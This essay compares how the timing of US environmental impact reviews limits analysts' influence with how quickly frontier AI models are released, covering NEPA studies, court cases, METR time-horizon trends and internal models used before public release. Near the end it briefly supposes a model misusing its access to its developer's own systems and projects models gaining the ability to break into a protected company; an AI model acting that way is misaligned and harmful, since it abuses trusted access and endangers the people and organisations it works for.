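Early scoping involves analysts sooner, but it cannot guarantee that the line officer still has an open mind. MacGregor and Seesholtz found that some rangers choose an alternative very early and may have one particular action in mind from start to finish, while others begin with a general idea and decide through their work with the specialists. The same ranger may do either, depending on the project.

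Stern and Mortimer (2009), in *Exploring National Environmental Policy Act Processes Across Federal Land Management Agencies*, asked staff at the Forest Service, the National Park Service and the Bureau of Land Management when the final decision on a project had become clear. Of the 15 answers they list, five put it no later than the end of work on alternatives, before most of the analysis. Another four put it between then and the publication of the draft statement, and six put it after the public had commented on the draft. The sample was too small to represent any of the agencies, but it shows that the decision can still be open late in a review, and that two teams following the same official steps may have very different amounts of time to influence the outcome.

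Team leaders may not realise how little time they have. For *Decision making, procedural compliance, and outcomes definition*, Stern and Predmore (2011) ran two online surveys about recently completed Forest Service reviews. They surveyed both team leaders and line officers, whereas their 489-project survey covered only team leaders. Team leaders tended to see the decision as closely linked to the review, while line officers more often saw the two as separate. Line officers also associated a good outcome more closely with meeting the agency's goals and running an efficient process.

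A team leader who expects the review to produce the decision will assume she has until the end to make her case. But if the ranger chose an alternative before she began, he may be waiting only for a document that will stand up in court. Stern and Predmore weighed the arguments for combining the review with decision making and for keeping them separate, and concluded that separation is riskier. Their evidence is people's descriptions of their own work, so it cannot establish how often a line officer had in fact already decided.

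### Designs that change during the review

Environmental impact assessment began with NEPA, and more than 100 countries now have some form of it. In many of them, the company that wants to build carries out the study and a public authority decides whether to give permission. *The interminable issue of effectiveness* (Cashmore, Gwilliam and colleagues, 2004) reviewed research, most of it from Europe, on what these assessments achieve. Several British studies found that developers had modified between half and two thirds of projects. Most changes were "fine tuning", such as measures to reduce a particular kind of damage. Changes to basic matters such as location were rare.

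Assessment had even less effect on whether projects went ahead. Cashmore and colleagues describe a 1997 study of 40 British planning decisions, in which planning officers thought only one would have gone the other way without an assessment. The study also supports the idea that timing matters, because developers modified 31% of the projects only before publishing the assessment report and 16% only afterwards.

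Cashmore and colleagues suspect that assessment has a limited effect largely because specialists produce a separate report without working out what the designers or officials need to know and when. Engineers also keep revising the design while the specialists write, which many procedures don't account for, so the report may describe an outdated version. One study found that developers changed half of the designs after publication, which could make the report's proposals for reducing harm obsolete. An analyst can therefore miss her chance to influence a project even when nobody has made a final decision, because the design she is studying has already changed.

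For *The Influence of EA on Proposal Planning and Design*, Gronow interviewed 51 people in Australia, including project managers, regulators, consultants and campaigners. All said that assessment frequently or always had some influence on plans and designs, although the results varied a great deal. Many developers made changes before "screening", the step at which a regulator decides whether a project needs a formal assessment. They wanted to look responsible, avoid an outright refusal and get through the approval process more smoothly.

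Developers could act that early because they already had some information about the site. Gronow suggests that baseline information, such as a map of where a rare plant grows, may matter more than a prediction of how the project will affect the plant. The map is available sooner, and an engineer can use it to route the road around the plant. Formal public comments tended to arrive too late for the developer to make changes, and a major change at that stage was very disruptive.

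Few of the organisations had a formal way of bringing the two kinds of work together. One project manager described the usual approach as a lot of separate work that people hoped would "magically come together". Much depended on whether the individual engineer and environmental specialist got on.

Assessment can have an effect even earlier, by keeping some projects from being proposed. MacGregor and Seesholtz found that rangers screen projects before a review begins and set aside those they think unlikely to survive it. Cashmore and colleagues cite some evidence that the prospect of assessment deters the most damaging proposals. Developers may be responding to their own guesses about what an analyst would find.

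### The legal rule against committing first

American federal judges developed a rule that an agency must complete its environmental study before it makes an "irreversible and irretrievable commitment of resources". The rule gives agencies a legal reason to start the study on time. *Metcalf v. Daley* (2000), a ruling by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, shows how judges determine when an agency has made that commitment.

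The Makah, a tribe in Washington State with a treaty right to hunt whales, stopped whaling in the 1920s because commercial whaling had nearly wiped out the gray whale. After the species recovered, they asked the government to help them resume. In March 1996 the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) signed an agreement to seek a quota for the tribe from the International Whaling Commission. NOAA did not promise an environmental assessment until July 1997, after a lawyer for opponents of the hunt complained. It published the final version on October 17, four days after renewing its agreement with the tribe and one day before the commission met. The assessment found that the hunt would have no significant effect on the environment.

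The judges ruled two to one that NOAA had done its assessment too late. They placed the "point of commitment" at the signing of the 1996 agreement, because NOAA might have had to break its contract if it had later found serious harm. NOAA could have avoided the problem by making its promise depend on the result of the assessment. It began the assessment 16 months after the commitment point and finished in about 12 weeks, so a three-year study started at the same time would have been just as late. The majority also thought the earlier promise had very likely slanted the assessment's conclusions.

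The court ordered NOAA to suspend the agreement and redo the assessment under conditions that would ensure it was objective. The government did so and approved the whaling plans a second time. In *Anderson v. Evans*, the Ninth Circuit found that the new assessment left substantial questions open, and it required a full EIS. Starting again had not changed the agency's preference, but it gave opponents another chance to test the evidence.

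The same court had applied similar reasoning to the Forest Service in *Thomas v. Peterson* (1985). The agency wanted to build a logging road first and study the timber sales afterwards. The court required an EIS before the agency approved the road, because the sales would look much more attractive once the money for the road had been spent.

An agency can follow the rule and still become very reluctant to turn back, because the rule applies only to contracts and other firm commitments. The Ninth Circuit stressed that an agency may still identify the option it prefers before finishing an EIS. In another case the court accepted a tentative logging schedule because the Forest Service could still change it. In the 1970s, the General Services Administration's procedures already banned "irrevocable" steps, such as buying land, before the statement was complete. Its staff still chose sites, opened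 negotiations with the owners and, in two cases, awarded design contracts before then.

How far the rule still applies is also less certain now that the council has rescinded the regulations the Ninth Circuit largely relied on, although most projects must still wait for the review under USDA's own policy.

### The case for an early preference

Judge Andrew Kleinfeld, who dissented in *Metcalf*, thought the majority's demand was unrealistic because an agency normally knows what it wants before it begins an assessment. Otherwise, it would have no reason to prepare one. He argued that judges should read the document for distortions or missing alternatives, and that his colleagues had not identified any. If courts treated a recorded preference as evidence of bias, he thought, officials would stop recording it and choose authors they could trust to agree with them.

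Kleinfeld also thought the commitment point came later. The commission might well have refused the quota, and NOAA still had to issue regulations before anyone could hunt a whale. The assessment and its supporting documents ran to 200 pages, much of it expensive expert work. He compared preparing all that before the hunt was possible to booking the hall and paying the band before the couple had got engaged.

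That objection is stronger when a project is less likely to go ahead. The General Services Administration had made a similar complaint to GAO, saying that it would waste money on statements for buildings that Congress might not approve. GAO replied that the committees had rejected only one of the agency's nine most recent requests, and that the statements in its sample cost about a tenth of 1% of construction costs on average. An early study therefore risks little money when a building will almost certainly go ahead, but the whale quota was much less likely to go ahead.

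An early preference can also help the analysts. If a ranger favours one of five possible routes, the team can spend its limited field seasons on that route and the strongest alternative instead of surveying all five thinly. Officials told Stern and Mortimer that their training and experience often made the right choice clear long before the end of the process. One said he needed much less written analysis once he had seen the resources for himself. Even when the main decision was clear from the beginning, the details usually stayed flexible until the end.

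The analyst's difficulty begins when the line officer is no longer willing to give up the preferred option. Another official told Stern and Mortimer that if the review showed all the effects counting against a choice he had already made, he would have to reconsider, or at least admit that publicly and explain why he was going ahead anyway.

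## How in-house analysts used the time, and what long reviews cost them

An analyst can need months to give a line officer a reason to reconsider, even if he is willing to. She has to show that the harm is likely, then find an alternative he could approve. Much of that work has to wait for the right season or for colleagues who are busy with other projects.

### From field notes to a changed design

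Suppose a biologist suspects that goshawks nest in a stand of trees the Forest Service wants to log. She can look for nests only in spring. If she finds none, the birds may have left for good or may have had a bad year, and she needs a second spring to tell the difference. If the review spans only one spring, she may have to write that goshawks "could be present". A line officer can dismiss that sentence much more easily than a map showing three nests.

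Some evidence suggests that teams value this work. In their survey of 489 Forest Service reviews, Stern and Predmore found that team leaders who thought they had used the best available biological and physical science also tended to say that the project had met the agency's goals and NEPA's requirements. In the more difficult projects, no other factor had a stronger correlation with that outcome. But the same person rated both, so a leader who was pleased with a project may also have rated its science generously.

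Once the biologist has her map, she can propose moving the cut to another stand. The proposal is of little use to a line officer until an engineer has checked that trucks can get there and someone has worked out what the move would cost and what the timber is worth. If the first idea fails, the analysts need time to try a second.

Some teams discuss most of the project together, while in others the specialists write their own chapters and meet only for updates. Stern and Predmore asked at which stages the teams had collaborated. Leaders gave better ratings on all four outcomes in the study when their teams had worked together on the statement of purpose and need, and on three of the four when they had worked together on the alternatives. Collaboration during the analysis itself made no measurable difference. The correlations were weak, all below 0.2 where 1 is a perfect match, but they suggest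 that time together is most useful early, while the team is still deciding what problem to solve and how.

An analyst can also influence a project through drafts. An engineer who would never read a report on trout may pay attention to a paragraph saying that his road needs a bridge where he has drawn a culvert. He will probably object, and from the argument the analyst learns which parts of the design he cares about and which he would readily give up. By the third draft, he may have agreed to the bridge in exchange for her dropping a complaint about the gravel pit.

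### Allies outside the agency

None of this explains why an agency that wants to build a dam would listen to a fish biologist. *Can NEPA change agency decisionmaking?*, a 2025 Legal Planet post by the legal scholar Eric Biber, points out that NEPA's supporters believed agencies cared too little about the environment, and that an agency that doesn't care could treat the new information as useless paperwork.

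The political scientist Serge Taylor gave the best-known answer in *Making Bureaucracies Think* (1984), a study of the Army Corps of Engineers and the Forest Service. Both agencies had to bring in environmental specialists to write impact statements. Taylor argued that these specialists and the agencies' outside critics depended on each other. The specialists knew what was wrong with a project but had little authority over it. The critics could cause political trouble or go to court, but they needed the specialists' analysis to know what to attack.

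Suppose a Corps biologist calculates that a dam will release water too warm for salmon. She puts the calculation in the draft statement, which will go to the state fish agency and to environmental groups. Her project manager expects them to demand an answer, so he agrees to move the outlet to a colder part of the reservoir before the draft goes out and anyone objects.

Her argument works only if the outsiders will have time to read the draft and respond while the manager can still change the dam, and if they can make trouble for him when he ignores them. Taylor wrote about a period when agencies had to publish drafts. When an agency skips the draft, as USDA's rules now allow, a manager has less reason to settle in advance.

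Other agencies seem to be more useful allies than the general public. Stern and Predmore found that leaders whose teams had worked effectively with other agencies were more likely to report that the project had met its goals, and rated public relations and team morale higher. The public's influence was weakly related to public relations and to no other outcome. But leaders who saw public involvement as a formality that rarely improves decisions reported less efficient reviews and lower morale.

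The specialists also changed the agencies from within. Legal Planet points out that an agency full of civil engineers tends to think about how to build a dam. Hiring fisheries scientists adds people who are likely to care about the fish.

This kind of influence takes years to build, but no single review has to last that long. An engineer who has worked with the same biologist on three dams may phone her before he draws the fourth. That habit could form just as well over three one-year reviews as over one three-year review, provided the engineer and the biologist both stay in their jobs.

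### Independence or an early seat

An agency has to decide where to place its analysts. A biologist who reports to the manager of the dam project will hear about the dam early, but may find it awkward to tell her boss that it is a bad idea. One who works in a separate office can be blunter, but people may not consult her until there is something to review.

For *Structure and Process* (2017), Shapiro interviewed 32 people, half of whom worked on environmental impact assessment and half on cost-benefit analysis. Together they had conducted or reviewed more than a thousand analyses. He found that the more independent analysts were better able to challenge the decision their agency preferred, but the agency brought them in later. Independence may also have limited their long-term effect on the agency's culture, because an analyst in another building has fewer chances to change how engineers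 think.

Independent reviewers do worse on the timing test because they start closer to the commitment point. A long review can partly make up for this. A reviewer who arrives six months into a four-year study may still have time for fieldwork and a redesign, while one who arrives six months into a one-year study probably has time only to comment on what others have done. Involving independent analysts from the start therefore matters more when reviews are short.

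Shapiro's interviewees clearly preferred independence despite its drawbacks. They may be right, since early access is of little use to an analyst who is afraid to speak up. But they were describing the conditions they wanted to work in, and an analyst who is freer to object could still change fewer projects.

### The long review that agencies tried to avoid

Analysts could also benefit from the prospect of a long review, even if the review never took place. An agency that expects an EIS to take years has a strong reason to design a project that doesn't need one. If a timber sale would require an EIS because its new road crosses a trout stream, the district ranger can drop the crossing, add a wide strip of uncut trees along the bank, and order an EA instead. The EA then supports what lawyers call a "mitigated" finding of no significant impact, meaning that the project as altered will not have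 one.

Karkkainen's *Information-Forcing Environmental Regulation* (2006) compares the EIS to what contract scholars call a "penalty default", a rule that applies unless the parties arrange something else and is deliberately unpleasant so that they will. Congress designed the EIS for a different purpose, to improve decisions by informing officials and exposing them to public pressure. But in Karkkainen's account, the full EIS became so slow and expensive that agencies would take real steps to reduce environmental harm early in order to avoid preparing one.

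This gives the in-house analyst a good bargaining position. She knows roughly how much harm counts as "significant", and she can tell the ranger which changes would bring the project below that level. The ranger gets his timber sale perhaps two years sooner, and the trout's habitat is preserved. She may have more influence in the few weeks before the agency chooses the type of review than during a three-year EIS, when the ranger no longer has anything to gain by changing the project early.

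Nobody knows how often this happens, because agencies don't have to report EAs to any central office. Karkkainen thinks mitigated findings probably made up a large share of the roughly 50,000 findings of no significant impact that agencies produced each year. He cites a 1993 survey in which nine agencies said between 11% and 50% of their EAs ended in mitigated findings. Another agency put the figure at 95%, and some said they rarely or never used the method. A federal appeals court accepted the practice in 1982, provided the added measures "completely compensate" for the harm.

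The arrangement's main weakness is that the agency chooses protective measures without the study that would show whether they are the right ones. A project that needs mitigation to avoid an EIS was, by definition, close to or above the threshold for one. The ranger might protect the stream and never learn that the road also cuts through a slope likely to slide. William Rodgers, an environmental law scholar whom Karkkainen quotes, called the practice "suspiciously circular" because the agency justifies skipping the full study by saying it has already considered the dangers carefully.

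Agencies may also not carry out the measures they promise. Karkkainen notes that NEPA does not clearly require them to, and that courts have disagreed about how binding the measures must be. Agencies also don't normally check afterwards whether the measures worked. If the uncut strip along the stream is too narrow, silt reaches the trout, but the file still records no significant impact. In *Toward a smarter NEPA* (2002), he proposed that agencies monitor projects after approval and adjust the protection when the results are worse than predicted. This would give analysts some influence after the decision as well as before it.

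An agency may also avoid an EIS by doing nothing, even when a project would help the environment. Legal Planet gives the example of managing forests to reduce the risk of fire. The prospect of a long review could deter an agency from thinning an overgrown forest.

If Karkkainen is right, faster reviews weaken analysts' influence over project design. When a typical EIS took three and a half years and an EA took under one, a ranger could save more than two and a half years by reducing his project's harm enough to need only an EA. Under the 2023 deadlines he saves about a year, or about six months when an applicant pays for a faster review, so he has less reason to give up the road. On the other hand, some projects that agencies would once have scaled back to fit an EA may now get a full EIS, so analysts will know more about a more harmful design.

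### What the years cost the team

Reviews take a lot of staff time. In 2006, nearly 8,000 Forest Service employees worked on nearly 6,000 reviews, at a cost of $365 million (Stern, Predmore and colleagues, 2010, *The meaning of the National Environmental Policy Act within the U.S. Forest Service*). The average was about $61,000 per review, including small reviews as well as large ones. A hydrologist who spends a third year on one contested timber sale can't spend that time on the next one, where she might be able to give advice before the roads are planned.

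A long review also gives people more time to leave. If each member of a hypothetical team of five specialists has a 15% chance of changing jobs in any year, the chance that all five are still there is 44% after one year and 4% after four. This is why a team is unlikely to finish a long EIS with all its original members. When a botanist leaves, her successor inherits the plant surveys but not her memory of what the engineer agreed to in a meeting two years earlier.

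Stern and Predmore identified 653 people who had led at least one of the 1,724 reviews that the Forest Service completed between January 2007 and December 2009. They asked each leader about a single review, choosing an EIS over an EA where they could, and 75% replied. The leaders rated how efficient the review had been, how well it had met the goals of the agency and of NEPA, and how it had affected relations with the public, the team's morale, and the team's willingness to work together again.

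The study separates 83 simple projects from 405 "challenging" ones, which had at least moderate controversy, complexity or uncertainty. The table shows correlations for the challenging projects, on a scale from −1 to 1. "None" means the correlation was too weak to distinguish from chance.

| Factor | Goals met | Efficiency | Public relations | Effect on team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader felt empowered | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
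| Disagreement within the team | −0.36 | −0.23 | −0.27 | −0.46 |
| Turnover of team members | none | −0.23 | −0.17 | −0.22 |
| Turnover of the team leader | −0.12 | −0.13 | −0.12 | −0.16 |
| Turnover of the decision maker | none | −0.12 | none | −0.17 |
| Pressure from above | −0.13 | none | −0.12 | −0.19 |
| When the preferred option became clear | none | none | none | none |

Turnover was modestly associated with worse results. Changes in team membership had a correlation of −0.23 with leaders' ratings of how efficient their reviews were, so they account for only about 5% of the variation in those ratings. Turnover among specialists was not significantly linked to whether the project met its goals, so new arrivals may slow the work more than they harm the result. Losing the leader was weakly associated with worse ratings on every measure.

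The direction of cause is also uncertain. Losing a biologist can delay a review, but a long, miserable review can also lead a biologist to leave. Disagreement was more common in teams with higher turnover, which fits both explanations.

Good results were much more strongly associated with having an empowered leader than with low turnover. Empowered leaders were those who felt free to act as the clear leader of the project. They were more likely to feel this way if they had training and experience and if the line officer communicated clearly and made the project a priority. A long review puts those conditions at risk. A ranger who has told the team what he needs may move to another district in the second year, and his replacement may have different priorities or none.

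The row on pressure from above comes closest to measuring time. It combines pressure to finish promptly with pressure to meet targets and to satisfy the decision maker. Leaders who felt more of this pressure did not report more efficient reviews, and they gave slightly worse ratings on the other three outcomes. Because the measure mixes three kinds of pressure, it cannot show the effect of a deadline alone. Still, the result gives managers little reason to expect that putting pressure on a team will make its review more efficient.

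Stern and Predmore found no direct correlation between the outcomes teams reported and the point at which the preferred option became clear (last row). This is surprising given the evidence that late reviews change little, because if line officers often make up their minds early, one might expect their teams to report worse outcomes. The timing had only an indirect role. When the preferred option emerged after the draft, early teamwork and public influence mattered more for public relations.

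This may be because the leaders rated whether the decision met the project's purpose, whether the agency had disclosed the effects, and whether the decision had kept harm low, but not whether the analysis changed anything. A leader could give high marks to a smooth review that approved what the ranger had wanted from the first day. The study also relies entirely on the leaders' opinions, and the researchers describe the results as one version of the story. They did not test how review length affected any of the outcomes.

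### Spending the line officer's patience

Lost goodwill is the hardest effect of a long review to measure. The line officer waits for his project while the analyst works on the review, and the two often want different things from the process.

In May 2008, Stern and colleagues surveyed 3,321 Forest Service employees who worked on NEPA reviews, about 53% of those they contacted. They asked each person to choose up to three signs of a successful review. Among the specialists who do most of the daily work, 38% chose a decision that minimises environmental harm, compared with 24% of line officers. Getting the project carried out was chosen by 40% of line officers and 31% of the specialists.

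Line officers and specialists differed in their priorities, but the gap was small. On a seven-point scale, line officers rated efficiency and implementation 5.7 on average, and specialists rated them 5.4. For reducing harm, the averages were 5.1 and 5.3. Both groups put full disclosure of the environmental analysis at or near the top of their lists, and 13% of each group chose finishing on time as one of their three signs of success. Line officers seem to want a finished project more than a fast review, although a slow review holds up the project.

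Their incentives help explain this. Line officers have to deliver results that the agency can count, such as timber harvested or miles of stream restored, which one employee called "quantifiable widgets". Regional offices, national headquarters or Congress can tie the officers' budgets to those results. Specialists answer to the line officer, but they may also feel responsible to local residents and to their discipline. One specialist wrote that it was "very dangerous" to limit specialists' analysis or to press them for a particular conclusion.

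When a biologist asks for a second spring of goshawk surveys, she is asking the ranger to delay what his superiors will judge him on. He may agree once. But if she then asks for surveys of woodpeckers, and later of frogs, he may start to treat the review as an obstacle and look for a way around it. One employee with 30 years in the service could recall only "a handful of line officers" who had really used the process to improve their decisions, and thought most saw it as something to get through.

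There were exceptions in every group, and other employees described line officers who used the review to make better choices. But an analyst who wants to be heard has to limit her requests. She is likely to do better asking for the one study that could change the design than insisting on every study that would make the document more complete.

### Whether longer reviews change more decisions

Taylor, Shapiro, Karkkainen, and Stern and Predmore did not compare long reviews with short ones to see which changed more decisions. GAO's 1977 audit doesn't allow that comparison either, because most of the projects it covered were already past planning when NEPA took effect. The idea that a longer review gives analysts more influence is therefore an inference from the work they do. A review will probably change less if it leaves no time for a spring goshawk survey or for an engineer to redesign the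 project.

Comparing short and long reviews would not be enough to show whether more time leads to more changes. Controversial projects take longer, and they also attract the outside critics who, according to Taylor, make managers listen to their own specialists. Controversy could therefore cause both the long reviews and the changes. The comparison would also count projects that agencies softened to avoid an EIS as short reviews with few changes, even though the biggest change came before the review began.

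The recent deadlines allow a better test. Researchers could take similar projects from before and after 2023, find the earliest internal design for each, and measure how much the approved version differs from it. They would need the agencies' planning files as well as the published statements, because a road the ranger dropped in the first month may never have appeared in a draft.

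## How often frontier AI models are released

A biologist who asks for a second spring of goshawk surveys is asking for another year of environmental review. In the year to mid-November 2026, OpenAI released seven frontier models and Anthropic released six. The table lists releases by those two companies and Google since January 2025, with the first model of each new generation in bold.

| OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
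|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5: Feb 27, 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: Feb 24, 2025 | Gemini 2.0 Pro: Feb 5, 2025 |
| o3: Apr 16, 2025 | **Claude Opus 4**: May 22, 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro: Mar 25, 2025 |
| **GPT-5**: Aug 7, 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1: Aug 5, 2025 | **Gemini 3 Pro**: Nov 18, 2025 |
| GPT-5.1: Nov 12, 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5: Sep 29, 2025 | Gemini 3.1 Pro: Feb 19, 2026 |
| GPT-5.2: Dec 11, 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5: Nov 24, 2025 | **Gemini 4**: by Nov 2026 |
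| GPT-5.3-Codex: Feb 5, 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6: Feb 5, 2026 | |
| GPT-5.4: Mar 5, 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview: Apr 7, 2026 | |
| GPT-5.5: Apr 23, 2026 | **Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5**: Jun 9, 2026 | |
| GPT-5.6: early Jul 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1: Sep 1, 2026 | |
| **GPT-6 Astra**: Sep 3, 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2: Nov 9, 2026 | |
| GPT-6.2 Astra: mid-Nov 2026 | | |

The table includes a model if it belonged to the company's most capable line when it came out, even if only a few partners could use it at first. This excludes smaller and cheaper models. It also excludes Claude Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5.5, because Anthropic already had the more capable Mythos line by then. The companies therefore release models more often than the table shows.

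Some of the dates are less certain than others. For Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, the table uses the dates on which METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, published its summaries of pre-release tests, June 9 and September 1. GPT-5.6 became generally available nearly two months before GPT-6 Astra, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Releases New GPT-6 Astra Frontier Model*, which puts GPT-5.6's release in early July. Google's list may be missing releases between February and November 2026, so its median below uses only the three earlier intervals.

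| Company | Median gap, all releases | Gap between new generations |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | about 8 weeks | 13 months (GPT-5 to GPT-6) |
| Anthropic | about 10 weeks | just under 13 months (Claude 4 to Claude 5) |
| Google | about 13 weeks | about 12 months at most (Gemini 3 to Gemini 4) |

A release is "major" here if the whole number in the model's name goes up, and an update if it doesn't. Each company has only one gap between major releases in this period, so its median is that gap.

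The rule is easy to apply, but it depends on names that companies choose. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview, treats that model as an unusually large jump, though its name had no new number. METR found the results of Mythos 5, which did get a new number, consistent with a "roughly on-trend" advance. If Mythos Preview counts as major too, Anthropic's two gaps become about ten months and two months, with a median of six.

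### What sets the pace

Companies can release models this often partly because they don't have to start from scratch each time. Pretraining a new base model is slow and expensive, but a company can put an existing one through more post-training and sell the result as an update. Much of this post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training makes it more likely to repeat what succeeded. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that this method has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

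Companies rarely disclose which models share a base, so it's hard to say how many releases came about this way, but not all of them did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits pretraining as well as reinforcement learning and alignment work, and *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that Mythos Preview's jump came from a larger class of model.

Rivals' launches seem to affect when companies release their models. Four of OpenAI's 11 releases in the table came within three days of one of Anthropic's, including GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 on the same day. If the two companies' dates were unrelated, we would expect about one. The three-day cutoff is arbitrary, though, and the pattern doesn't show who was reacting to whom. When GPT-6 Astra came out, Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) said that OpenAI had fallen behind its rivals' "breakneck pace".

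Customer demand probably also encourages faster releases, but the evidence for this is weaker. OpenAI sells its models to ChatGPT subscribers and to developers who build products on them, and a developer can often switch to a rival's model without much work. There is no public figure for how many customers a company would lose by waiting another month.

AI also does a growing share of the research. METR staff spent more than 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewing employees and studying internal data, for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They measured progress with the AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the main result, that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95%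 confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

These figures are uncertain. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other developers' models gave 1.4 times. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* states that Claude can match or beat skilled humans at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that it is much weaker at choosing goals. An AI that runs experiments quickly can shorten the wait for the next model even if people choose the experiments.

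Faster research has not shortened the gaps between Anthropic's releases, at least for the models in the table. The average gap was 68 days up to Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and 70 days afterwards. If capabilities grew nearly twice as fast over the later period, each new model was a bigger step from the last, and testers had more new behaviour to understand in the same period of about ten weeks between launches.

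### What fits into 26 months

The median time for an EIS finished in 2024 was 2.2 years, or about 26 months. The average gap between releases is more useful than the median for estimating how many fit into that time, because it reflects the long gaps too. OpenAI's average is about nine weeks and Anthropic's about ten. At those rates, OpenAI would release 12 or 13 frontier models during one typical EIS, and Anthropic would release 11. Each company would also start about two new generations of models.

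A company can have longer to test a model than the gap between releases, because it can work on several models at once and start testing one before it releases the previous one. But if the same small team has to check every model, frequent releases will limit how long it can spend on each.

Counting releases also doesn't show how much the models change. METR's best-known measure of that is the "time horizon", which rates a task by how long it takes a skilled person. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR mostly hires professionals to do the tasks and records how long they take. It then has an AI agent try each task several times and fits a curve to the results:

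chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time a skilled person needs for a task, h is the model's time horizon, and b sets how sharply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The chance of success is one half when t equals h, so a model with a two-hour horizon should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

The horizon measures the difficulty of the task, not how long the AI works. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a model has an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

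In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. If that rate held for the length of a typical EIS:

26 months ÷ 3.6 months per doubling ≈ 7.2 doublings

2^7.2 ≈ 150

If the best model could handle one-hour tasks when the review began, its successors could handle 150-hour tasks by the end, or nearly four weeks of full-time work. The highest horizon Kinniment and colleagues reported for a public model was about 27 hours. A 150-fold rise from there would mean tasks that take a person about two years.

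That projection depends on the rate staying the same for more than two years, and small changes in the rate make a large difference:

| Doubling time | Doublings in 26 months | Increase in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 3.24 months (10% shorter) | 8.0 | about 260-fold |
| 3.6 months | 7.2 | about 150-fold |
| 3.96 months (10% longer) | 6.6 | about 95-fold |
| 7 months | 3.7 | about 13-fold |

The 7-month row uses the slower trend that METR (2026) found in its original data for 2019 to 2025. The 10% range comes from *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, in which ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the time horizons were much less certain.

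The longest tasks cause much of that uncertainty, because METR has fewer of them and often has to estimate how long a person would need. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon METR put at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR has since added longer tasks.

Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* calculated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, or doubling about every 3.6 months. It predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of spending on computing. The November figure shows no slowdown from that rate yet. Companies could also slow progress deliberately. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some reinforcement learning to improve safety.

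Naam (2026) raises a different objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, that the measure is a poor guide to ordinary work. He used METR's trend to estimate the length of task that current models should be able to complete 80% of the time. His estimates were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figures for work inside the company, and 41 times longer than Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew more slowly than the trend between June and October.

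Some of that difference is expected. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear instructions, while real work often depends on knowing a project's history. METR warns against treating the two as equal. It also found models weaker at tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff did not consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful. The 150-fold figure is therefore a projection for one kind of task, mostly in software, and doesn't mean models would be 150 times more useful or more dangerous.

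Even the slowest rate in the table would be a problem for a reviewer who spent 26 months on one assessment. She might find that a model could not break into a well-protected company because the attack would take a skilled person 40 hours and the model usually failed at tasks that would take a person more than five hours. A 13-fold rise in that limit would put the attack within reach of later models before she finished the assessment.

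### Models in use before release

Public release dates also understate the problem, because a company's own staff often have a better model than its customers do. A chart in METR's November report shows Anthropic's public and internal models by AECI score, and dates each internal model from when most employees could use it.

Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* uses the chart to compare the best internal and public models day by day from late February to late September 2026. The internal models were ahead by about 5 points on average, or 5.4 after allowing for the period when Anthropic had rolled back Fable.

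In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz equates 1.5 points with about a month of progress, so five points would be a little over three months. This rough conversion suggests that Anthropic's staff were more than one release ahead of the public.

Mythos Preview fits that estimate. Anthropic's staff started using it 15 weeks before June 9, when Fable 5 became the first model of that class available to the general public.

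Some models are never released to the public, so a list of launches omits them. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, for example, described "Model 2", which was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and which the company meant to use only internally.

The internal models also affect estimates of the pace. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at the public models could conclude that Mythos was a single jump and that progress otherwise continued at its old rate. Including the recent internal models helped raise the estimate of Anthropic's acceleration from about 1.7 times to about 1.9 times.

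The right deadline for a safety researcher depends on the harm she is looking for. If she worries that customers will use a model to attack hospitals, she has until the public release. But she needs to know whether the model will misuse its access to the company's own systems before her colleagues start working with it, which may be three months earlier.

### Reviewing something that may be replaced

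Engineers may revise a dam's design while a biologist studies the project, but it usually remains a dam on the same river, so her salmon counts are still useful even if the turbines change.

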